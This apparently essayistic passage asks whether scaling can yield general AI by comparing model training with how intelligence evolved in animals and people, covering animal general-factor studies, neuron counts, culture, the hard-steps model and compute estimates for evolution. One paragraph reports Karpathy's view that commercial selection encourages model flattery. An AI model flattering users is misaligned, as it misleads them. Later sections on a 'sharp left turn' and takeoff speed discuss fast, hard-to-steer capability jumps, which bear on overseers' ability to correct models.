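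Among the leading figures, Brockman comes closest to saying that scaling is enough. He said in 2026 that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected to reach it within a couple of years, though in a jagged form. Altman is harder to place. He bet on a new architecture in early 2026, but Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he told a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The two are compatible if he expects AI to help find the architecture.

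Marcus and LeCun are the firmest critics of scaling. Marcus wrote in March 2026 that scaling had not led to AGI, and he still argues for hybrid and specialized systems. Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun said that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. In a February 2026 paper, he and his co-authors recommend world models and learning from unlabelled data. Neither position rules out spectacular results in mathematics, where there are reliable checkers.

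Sutskever describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". That doesn't mean he expects slow progress. In July 2026 he added a comment to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

Hassabis told Big Technology early in 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", perhaps in continual learning, memory and long-term planning. In CMSWire's version of the interview, he adds that, if pushed, he would say scaling existing ideas won't be enough. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, down from five to ten years in December 2025. Unless he has changed his mind about the breakthroughs, he must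 expect them very soon.

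## How general intelligence arose in animals and people

Supporters and critics of scaling both appeal to how general intelligence arose in people. If evolution produced it by enlarging an ordinary ape's brain, that favours the supporters. If it took a new kind of brain, or something outside the brain such as culture, the critics have a better case.

### What natural selection rewards

Natural selection favors only traits that help animals reproduce in their particular habitat. Animals vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and the traits of those that raise the most offspring become more common. Intelligence spreads only if its benefits for reproduction outweigh its drawbacks, and one large drawback is the energy it uses. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Intelligence also takes time to become useful. Shulman and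 Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that it is less useful in very dangerous places, where few animals live long enough to use what they have learned.

A special-purpose solution usually takes fewer resources than a general one. Birds that hide seeds need an excellent memory for places, and they can evolve one without becoming cleverer at other things. Such solutions can be very rigid. If something interrupts a digger wasp while it is measuring a hole for its larva, the wasp has to start the whole sequence again.

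For this reason, *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) calls general ability an evolutionary puzzle. It seems to need a lot of extra brain tissue, and it doesn't produce useful behaviour until the animal has learned something. A young animal with a flexible mind still has to work out which things around it matter and choose among countless possible responses, sometimes before a predator arrives.

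Their answer is social learning. A young orangutan follows its mother and watches what she handles and eats. She has survived to adulthood, so most of what it copies is useful. But watching is rarely enough, so the young orangutan also has to practise by trial and error. Practice uses attention, memory and learning that also help with other tasks. Selection for better social learners can therefore improve individual learning too, and general ability can grow even without direct selection for it.

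Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this idea in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean orangutans. Under similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems and at holding back a first impulse, as the theory predicts. However, the study compared only two species, and their habitats also differ in other ways.

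Octopuses are harder to explain because they are good at solving problems even though they hatch without parents to copy, mostly live alone and die within a few years. They may be a better fit for a rival theory, which holds that selection favours general ability directly because flexible animals cope better with unpredictable surroundings. Some evidence from birds supports this theory, since species that invent new ways of feeding more often tend to have larger brains and to colonize new places more successfully.

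### The general factor in other species

If animals have general ability, an individual that does well on one test should tend to do well on others, as people do. Researchers have looked for such a general factor most often in mice. The usual five tasks include finding the way through a maze, telling odours apart and learning to fear a signal. Mice that score high overall also tend to be better at ignoring distractions, and training a mouse's working memory raises its score on the general factor.

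Burkart and colleagues report that the first factor usually explains 30–40% of the differences between mice, and they note that the human figure is about 40%. But the share depends on the number of tests, as the formula in the section on AI abilities shows. Turning that formula round gives the average correlation that each result implies, if all the correlations in a study are equal:

| Animals tested | Tasks | Share in first factor | Implied average correlation |
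|---|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| 21 bowerbirds | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% | 0.33 |

If the first factor explained 40% of the variance in ten human tests, the correlation between tests would be 0.33. So mice look as general as people mainly because they take fewer tests. The bird results are even weaker than they look, because with 11 or 16 birds and six tasks, chance alone would typically put about a third of the variance in the first factor.

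Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) reached a similar figure in their meta-analysis, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, by directly averaging 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. They consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warn that reducing many tests to a few factors can give spurious results if done incorrectly.

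The true correlation may be higher, because animals are hard to test. A monkey may fail a task because it is frightened, distracted or not hungry. If half the variation in every score were noise of this kind, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. The evidence has also grown since the meta-analysis to include pigeons, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024).

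Whether chimpanzees show a general factor of intelligence depends on the statistical analysis used. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees a large set of tests and found no such factor. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 others most of the same tests, used a different analysis and found one. They estimated that genes accounted for about 53% of the differences among the chimpanzees on this factor.

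Comparisons between species give stronger results. Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species on how often researchers had seen them innovate, use tools, learn from each other, extract hidden food and deceive. One factor explained 65% of the differences, and species with larger brains scored higher. But the sample ran from lemur-like animals to great apes, and such a varied group makes a general factor look larger. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) compared 99 individuals from seven primate species and found no general factor.

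Even a clear general factor wouldn't show what natural selection acted on. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017) that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of an animal's mind. Direct evidence that general intelligence helps animals reproduce is mixed. Male bowerbirds that scored higher on a general factor mated more often in one study but not in another.

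Animals therefore probably have some general ability, though their skills are less strongly correlated than people's. This fits Burkart and colleagues' view that an animal's mind combines inherited special-purpose skills with others that the animal learns and practises until they become automatic.

### What set people apart

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. Researchers disagree about whether the important change was more neurons, a greater capacity for information, or a talent for learning from others.

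The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel emphasizes the number of neurons. To count them, she dissolves brain tissue into a liquid, mixes it evenly and counts the cell nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Neurons stay densely packed in larger primate brains. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 11 times as much, whereas a rodent brain with ten times as many weighs about 35 times as much. In her account, the human brain is a large but otherwise ordinary primate brain.

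The total number of neurons can't be what matters most, because an African elephant has about 257 billion. Herculano-Houzel points to the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that supports planning and reasoning. People have about 16 billion neurons there, and elephants have fewer than 6 billion. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, who used a different counting method, estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain human intelligence by itself.

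Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed a broader version in 2024. They argue that people can take in, hold and process more information than other animals, and that this general increase explains human intelligence better than separate inventions for language, number or social life. More capacity could look like a new ability. For example, doubling the number of items a mind can hold at once from four to eight raises the number of pairs it can compare from six to 28.

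*The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and people, partly supports them. It describes a continuum between the species, with working memory much more developed in people. But it reports that some functions have moved to different areas, and that an area at the very front of the brain has grown greatly and seems to help people link distant ideas and events. Evolution seems to have enlarged the primate brain and also rearranged it somewhat.

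The best-known evidence for social learning is a 2007 study in which Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, and others were social, such as following a gaze or copying a solution. The children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about half as many. Because the children were ahead only on the social tasks, the results are evidence against the idea that people simply have more of every ability.

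The comparison has two weaknesses. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children had many years of development ahead of them, so it can't rule out that human physical reasoning pulls ahead later. The apes also had to learn from and communicate with people instead of other apes. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) describes later experiments in which chimpanzees anticipated what somebody with a false belief would do. The children's advantage may therefore come more from wanting to learn from others than from understanding their minds.

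One reason may be that human babies are alert for months before they can move around, so they spend that time watching the people who care for them, whereas a young chimpanzee can soon explore on its own. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis along these lines by the psychologist Kliesch.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that social learning matters so much because culture accumulates. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, quote his remark that we stand on "the shoulders of a very large pyramid of hobbits". In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't prepare it in the way that made it safe. Their brains were as large as anyone's, but they didn't know the recipe,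 which no single person had worked out from scratch.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that people inherit ways of thinking, as well as knowledge, through culture. Reading is the clearest case, because writing is too recent for people to have evolved specifically to read, yet learning to read changes how the brain processes words. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds also depend heavily on cultural learning. This claim is more controversial, because these abilities appear in every known society and much earlier in childhood than reading.

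These accounts differ in how closely they resemble scaling:

| Account | What changed | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel | More neurons in the same kind of brain | More parameters |
| Cantlon and Piantadosi | More capacity to hold and process information | More parameters and computation |
| Henrich | More knowledge to learn from | More and better training data |
| Heyes | New ways of learning and thinking | A new training method |

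Old artefacts suggest that having the mental capacity for writing wasn't enough to produce it. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyses sequences of marks that hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe. It finds that the marks' entropy, which limits how much information they could carry, was similar to that of the earliest forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared more than 30,000 years later. Entropy doesn't show what the marks meant, or whether they carried as much information as they could have. But if their makers already had the capacity for something like writing, the long delay was due to culture rather than brains.

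Brain growth and culture probably reinforced each other. Larger brains let people learn more from others, and a richer culture made the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* contrasts this with another self-reinforcing process, in which people needed ever larger brains to outwit rivals who were also getting cleverer. In either case, much of the growth was fairly literal scaling, but it took place in animals that had an unusual amount to learn from each other.

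### Whether evolution converges

Evolution often produces similar traits in unrelated animals, such as wings in birds and bats. Biologists call this convergent evolution. If intelligence also evolved this way, any process that rewards problem-solving might tend to produce it.

Shulman and Bostrom note that octopuses, crows, ravens and elephants all have complex memories and can use tools, although they are only distantly related to people. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our line separated from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago, and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. She may have been drawing on her species'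 normal behavior, though, because Christian Rutz and colleagues found in 2016 that these crows often bend twigs when they make tools.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens on a version of Herrmann's tasks. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tasks, though not on the spatial ones.

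Intelligence in birds arose in a very different brain from that of mammals. A mammal's cortex is a folded, layered sheet, while most of a bird's forebrain consists of clusters of neurons without such obvious layers. A raven's whole brain weighs about 14 grams, but its neurons are so densely packed that its forebrain contains about 1.2 billion of them, roughly as many as a capuchin monkey's cortex. An octopus's nervous system is even less like a mammal's, with around two-thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons in its arms.

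Brains that are organized very differently can therefore reach similar levels of ability. This is evidence that levels of ability converge, but only on certain tasks and well below the human level. Patterns of strengths and weaknesses converge less, because each animal's strengths still reflect its way of life. For example, chimpanzees and orangutans extract hidden food from nuts and holes more than bonobos and gorillas do, which may help them on some tests but not others.

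It is harder to say whether the brain's workings converge, because brains with different layouts could carry out similar computations. In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues found that the forebrains of pigeons and owls are wired in a regular pattern much like that of the mammalian cortex. But *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) notes a proposal that animals do well on sets of tests mainly by learning associations, while people more often look for rules. If so, a general factor could appear in both animals and people but have different causes.

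There may also have been less convergence than the examples suggest. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, argue that all nonhuman vertebrates have the same kind of intelligence, and that apparent differences come from factors such as motivation and how well a test suits an animal's senses. If so, crows and apes may both have inherited their basic ways of learning from a common ancestor. Octopus intelligence would still have evolved independently, because the octopus line split off long before that ancestor lived.

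Even octopuses share some ancient biology with us. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Neurons are similarly ancient. An early nervous system that happened to be easy to extend could have made intelligence likely in every lineage that inherited it, even if such a system was unlikely to evolve in the first place.

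### Evolution as proof that intelligence is reachable

Human intelligence exists, so it is physically possible. Many people draw a stronger conclusion, that it can't be very difficult to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds and bats had demonstrated long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
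2. So it wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If a blind process could do it without extraordinary luck, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. So engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

Their main doubt concerns the second step. Suppose that intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who wonders how hard intelligence was to evolve must live on one of those planets, and will see that evolution succeeded there. They would see the same if it succeeded on every planet with life. Because of this observation selection effect, we seem unable to infer the odds from our own existence, just as a lottery winner can't infer the odds from having won.

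Philosophers disagree about whether that is right. In one thought experiment that shows this disagreement, God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in room 7 and know all this.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. The two effects cancel, so the odds are even.

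Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the universe would then contain far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The same reasoning implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are infinitely many.

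Under the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for evidence that our own existence didn't guarantee. Octopuses and crows provide some, because people could have evolved without them. Their abilities suggest that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to tool use and complex memory. They are much weaker evidence about the step from there to human-level intelligence, since no other lineage has reached it. People may be partly responsible for that, because they drove many species extinct and now occupy the niche that another intelligent toolmaker would need.

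In a set of slides, Shulman describes three possibilities that would fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step up from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses may be very hard, or the common ancestor may have happened to have a brain that was easy to extend.

Timing provides another clue. Suppose that a planet has to get through n hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that succeed within a habitable period of T years, the share that finish by time t is approximately

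share = (t / T)^n

Human intelligence arose about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period of roughly 5.5 billion years, with about 1.1 billion years remaining.

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | Practically none |

There could easily have been a few hard steps, but not hundreds. In the model, hard steps are also spread fairly evenly over time, and our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about 6 million years ago, or 0.1% of the habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably happened since then. This fits the view that the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain, although a single step could still have been very hard.

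*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) questions the model's assumption that human-like intelligence is so unusual that it needs a special explanation. Even microbes can sense changes around them and coordinate their responses. They do this using electrical excitability, which later became the basis of neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", though they weaken it under the self-sampling assumption. The third step needs separate support, because engineers might still fail for centuries to solve a problem that evolution solved in hundreds of millions of years. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 are better evidence of what engineers can build than octopus intelligence is. But those results cover only some human abilities, and evolution is still our only proof that one system can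 have all of them.

### How much computation evolution used

A more literal version of the argument is that engineers could copy evolution on a computer. In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation that would take, as one of several guides to the cost of training an AI that could transform the economy. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. It adds up the activity of every animal brain since the first neurons:

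total = time × animals alive at once × operations per animal per second

Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, nearly all animals were tiny, so Cotra took a nematode worm as typical. She assumed that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment and that each brain did the equivalent of 10^4 arithmetic operations a second. The total is

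10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations

Including large brains hardly changes the result. Today's 7 billion people, at 10^15 operations a second each, perform about as many operations as all those worms, but people didn't exist for most of the period.

Shulman and Bostrom reached a compatible figure in 2012 using a different method. They estimated that about 10^25 neurons are alive at once, mostly in insects and other small animals, and multiplied this by the computation needed to simulate one neuron. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to do between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, or about 10^38 to 10^51 operations in total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

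Sempere objects that Cotra counted the computation done by animals' brains but left out the computation needed to simulate their environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as do its own calculations, and a simulated animal similarly needs things to see, eat and run away from. Simulating a world as simple as the video game Minecraft would add almost no computation, while a realistic Earth might require far more than all the brains together. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates of 10^45 operations for simulating the whole Earth by a thermodynamic method and 10^60 for simulating its molecules, along with an allowance of up to six further orders of magnitude for selection effects. If only one planet in a million produced intelligence, an engineer would have to run evolution about a million times.

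Other considerations point the other way. Most natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and the same fatal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and use a much simpler environment. Shulman and Bostrom say the engineer's search could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution, and that nobody has a good way to tell which.

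The estimate is therefore useful only as a rough upper limit, and Cotra gave it a weight of just 10% in her forecast. AI training has used far less computation. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 2022, according to the AI safety centre CeSIA, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. These figures are at least a million billion times smaller than Cotra's figure for evolution, although the models had the advantage of learning from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

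## Whether training for generality leads somewhere other than evolution did

Evolution produced animals that could run, see and recognize rivals long before any could talk. Language models learned language first, and by 2026 they were proving theorems, though their training had never required them to find food. If the process that produces an intelligence shapes its strengths and gaps, models should differ from people even where they are equally capable.

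### The two processes side by side

| | Evolution | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Surviving offspring in a particular habitat | Accurate prediction of text, then correct answers and satisfied users |
| What the next generation receives | About 750 megabytes of DNA and, in people, culture | Data, code and often the old model's parameters or answers |
| Experience of one learner | A lifetime of sights, sounds and actions | Trillions of tokens, mostly written by people, plus practice tasks |
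| Limits on the learner | Lifespan, energy, one brain, slow communication | Cost of computation, context window, shortage of checkable tasks |
| Early abilities | Movement and sight | Language and factual knowledge |
| Late abilities | Language, then writing and mathematics | Research mathematics, long projects, physical work |

Natural selection provides very little feedback, because the events of a zebra's life affect the next generation's genes only through the number of offspring that she and her relatives raise. Pretraining provides feedback on billions of parameters at every token, so it can put far more information into a network than selection can put into a genome.

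Evolution and AI training also differ in how learning is passed on. A zebra that has learned which waterholes attract lions can't pass this on in her genes, so each foal has to copy the adults or find out for itself. A developer can copy a trained network exactly, start the next training run from it, or use its answers as training data.

### Old skills and recent ones

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers but couldn't match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The older skills feel easy because they work so well that we don't notice how complicated they are.

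The order in which AI acquired its abilities roughly fits the idea that training leads somewhere other than evolution did. Models can prove theorems, but V-JEPA 2 was slow to plan even simple robot movements. However, sight is far older than writing, and networks could also name the objects in photographs years before they could write a coherent essay.

The supply of data explains both cases better than the age of the skill. The internet contained millions of labelled photographs and an enormous amount of text, but almost no recordings of how hard fingers press on a wet glass. The data explanation predicts that physical skills will improve as recordings and simulations accumulate, while the age explanation predicts that they will stay difficult however much data developers collect. Claude Fable 5.2's success with a simulated robot favours the data explanation, although a simulation leaves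 out much of what makes real objects awkward to handle.

### How human limits shaped human thought

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths derives many features of human thought from limits on time, computation and communication.

People have little time to learn. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived, and a lifetime is less than a million hours. Since people can't get more data, they need good inductive biases, which are all the factors besides data that affect what a learner concludes. A gazelle relies on such biases to run soon after birth. AI developers usually find it easier to collect more data than to design better biases.

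Lifespan also affects when to stop exploring. Information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to use it, so it makes sense for children to explore and for older people to rely on what they know.

Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use about 50 moves. They work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side, with memorized sequences that fit in a short booklet. A program with enough computation can solve any cube in at most 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Some moves by AI systems seemed alien to Go experts for a similar reason. The moves slightly improved the odds many turns later and served no goal that the experts could identify.

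People also can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Losing an AI system would matter much less if it had already sent its experience to another copy. Griffiths sees teaching, writing and language itself as ways around this limit, and concludes that AI systems without the three limits may lack the traits that come from them.

Since 2020, AI systems have acquired some of these traits anyway. A standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps. Its context window is finite, so it keeps notes on long jobs. Developers divide large projects among many agents, which mostly communicate in text, as people do. This fits Griffiths' view that similar limits should produce similar traits. But the limits on models are much looser in some ways, since a developer can run thousands of copies and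 train the next model on what all of them did. We should therefore expect models to share some human habits of thought, but not all.

### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, thinks training has produced a new kind of intelligence. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responds to Rich Sutton, who wants AI to learn from its own experience as animals do and says that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost done.

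Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could never do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already supplied most of the ability, and much of what looks like learning is the brain maturing. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they start by training models to imitate human documents from the internet. Karpathy calls the results "ghosts", imperfect statistical replicas of what people have written. He suggests that ghosts may relate to animals as planes do to birds. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might remain different permanently and still be extremely useful.

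In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy attributed the differences between animal minds and language models to the pressures that shaped them. Natural selection gave animals a drive to stay alive, fear, curiosity and many abilities for dealing with friends and rivals. Language models first learn to imitate any kind of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches them to guess what a task rewards. Companies also choose between versions partly by which ones users come back to, which encourages flattery. Karpathy calls this commercial evolution.

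He thinks these pressures also explain why models are more jagged than animals. An animal has to cope with many different tasks and can die if it fails at any of them, whereas a model faces no comparable penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

This overstates how general the pressure on animals is. Selection tests animals only on the tasks that arise in their habitat, and abilities they no longer need tend to disappear. Some fish in dark caves have lost their eyes. Animals with rigid behavior, such as the digger wasp, have also survived for a very long time. Danger makes animals reliable at the tasks they regularly face, but it doesn't by itself make them good at unfamiliar ones. People probably owe their range of abilities to something more specific, such as social learning.

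In October 2025, Karpathy thought AI agents would need about a decade to become as useful as employees, and he said coding agents had helped little with his latest project because it was so unusual. Models improved much faster in the following year than these remarks suggested. But his contrast concerns where models' abilities come from, so it could be right even if models soon outperform people at everything.

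### What text carries over from evolution

Imitation should also make models more like people. Evolved minds wrote the text that models imitate, and it reflects their interests, emotions and concepts. To predict what a jealous character will do next, a model needs some grasp of jealousy, even though being jealous was never useful to it. Text also contains what culture has accumulated, including counting, written law and the experimental method. A model can therefore acquire in months some of what evolution and culture produced.

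A model trained on text acquires human abilities unevenly, because people rarely write down what every reader can already do. Many books explain tax law, but very few explain how to keep your balance while putting on a sock. Text therefore conveys recent, taught skills much better than ancient ones, and this difference would produce an order of learning like the one Moravec described.

If models learn by imitating people, they might also be unable to surpass them. An animal learns by predicting what it sees and hears, which the physical world produces, whereas a model learns by predicting text that people wrote. A model that imitated this text perfectly might be only as clever as the people who wrote it. There are at least three reasons to doubt that this limit holds.

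Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Chemists writing a paper can run an experiment and copy down the result. To predict that result from the description of the method, a model would have to understand the chemistry better than the chemists did.

A model can also cancel out the errors of the people it imitates. Suppose many weak chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among three bad ones, so each bad move appears 20% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always plays the most common move will play the best one every time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training a network on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. But a network trained on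 players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them, probably because their mistakes were less varied. Playing the most common move also can't produce a good move that hardly anyone in the data plays.

Training can go beyond imitation. Karpathy notes that AlphaZero, which never saw a human game of Go, beats AlphaGo, which started from human games. Mathematical results from 2026 show that reinforcement learning can take language models past what people have written, at least where a computer can check the answers. In fields without such checks, models could still be limited to what people have written.

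### Whether evolution corresponds to pretraining

Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it gives a network a useful starting point before it learns from reward. A popular version of this idea compares pretraining to evolution, and what a model learns from the text in its context to what a person learns in a lifetime.

If this is right, much of the apparent gap in sample efficiency comes from comparing a child, whom evolution has already prepared, with an untrained model. The fair comparison is between the child and a trained model given a new task. Models often do well in that comparison, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

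There is some evidence that learning from context resembles training. Karpathy describes experiments in which a network sees pairs of numbers that lie on a line, then has to complete a new pair. Researchers who examined such networks found signs that the layers carried out something like gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust parameters, but without changing any parameters. He stresses that nobody knows whether large language models do this.

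However, a genome is far too small to hold anything like a model's parameters. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, makes this objection and puts the genome at three gigabytes. The real figure is smaller, because each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four and so carries at most two bits:

3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes

An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 trillion bytes, more than 16,000 times the size of the genome. Patel concludes that evolution gave people a way to find knowledge, while pretraining gives AI models the knowledge.

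Karpathy largely agrees, but the zebra shows that a small genome can still build in a great deal. A short set of instructions can grow a large network if the network is regular enough, as the circuits for running may be. Evolution could not have supplied millions of unrelated facts, such as the capital of Peru, because they lack that regularity. Pretraining supplies both facts and ways of reasoning. Karpathy suspects that the facts get in the way, because models fall back on memory when a problem is new. He would like developers to remove much of the knowledge and keep the ways of reasoning, which he calls the "cognitive core".

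The other half of the analogy also has problems, because what a model learns from its context doesn't last. Karpathy compares the context to working memory and says models have no equivalent of sleep, during which people seem to move the day's experience into long-term memory.

Patel offers a calculation to explain why models seem so much more intelligent within a context. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each training token. For each token in its context, it stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, about 35 million times as much. But this ratio measures storage rather than learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits of information, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes is intermediate computation. Measured by information, the ratio is at most about 250.

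In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) disputes a conclusion people had drawn from the analogy between evolution and AI training. They argued that evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned so much faster than evolution that civilization appeared almost at once. Training might likewise produce something inside a model that improves far faster than training can improve it.

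Pope argues that human progress was sudden because of a peculiar bottleneck. Animals learn an enormous amount during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection changes their genes only slightly between generations. Selection has had about 240,000 generations of 25 years to change our genes since the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, while a 20-year-old has had about 400 million waking seconds to learn. Culture let people pass on the kind of learning that animals had been losing for hundreds of millions of years. AI developers already keep what a model learns, so AI training has no similar loss to fix.

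He exaggerates how much other animals lose, since some, such as young orangutans, learn from their mothers, but they still lose far more than people do. Karpathy accepts only part of the argument. He told Patel that language models had no real culture, because no model was writing books for other models to learn from. That was less true a year later, when models kept notes and developers trained them on each other's answers.

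*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to ignore evolution altogether. This is fair, because although Pope gives a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the jump that culture caused, he doesn't show that other jumps are impossible.

His critique also suggests a different pairing, in which evolution corresponds to the developers' choice of network and training method, and a lifetime to a training run. On that view, models really do learn from far more data than people do, and the gap still needs an explanation. Neither pairing fits completely. Griffiths gives a better description when he says that machine learning solves in one step a problem that evolution and individual learning solve separately in people. Pretraining does part of what evolution does and part of what individual learning does.

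### Christiano's argument for smoother progress

The same dispute has a version about the speed of progress. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over from the economist Robin Hanson as the main advocate of gradual change. Humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, which some people take as a sign that AI will also leap ahead once it crosses some threshold. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, disagrees, roughly as follows:

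1. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
2. So simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities went unused.
3. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour such abilities, they improved very quickly.
4. Developers select for usefulness all the time, so they will find such improvements early.
5. So the usefulness of AI should grow more smoothly than human abilities did.

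Christiano gave a test for this. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year.

Yudkowsky answered in a discussion that MIRI (2021) published. He accepted that evolution hadn't selected for usefulness, but thought the human case is still evidence about intelligence itself. With fairly few genetic changes, selection for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also design nuclear power plants. He concluded that there must be designs that bring many abilities at once, and that developers might find one suddenly.

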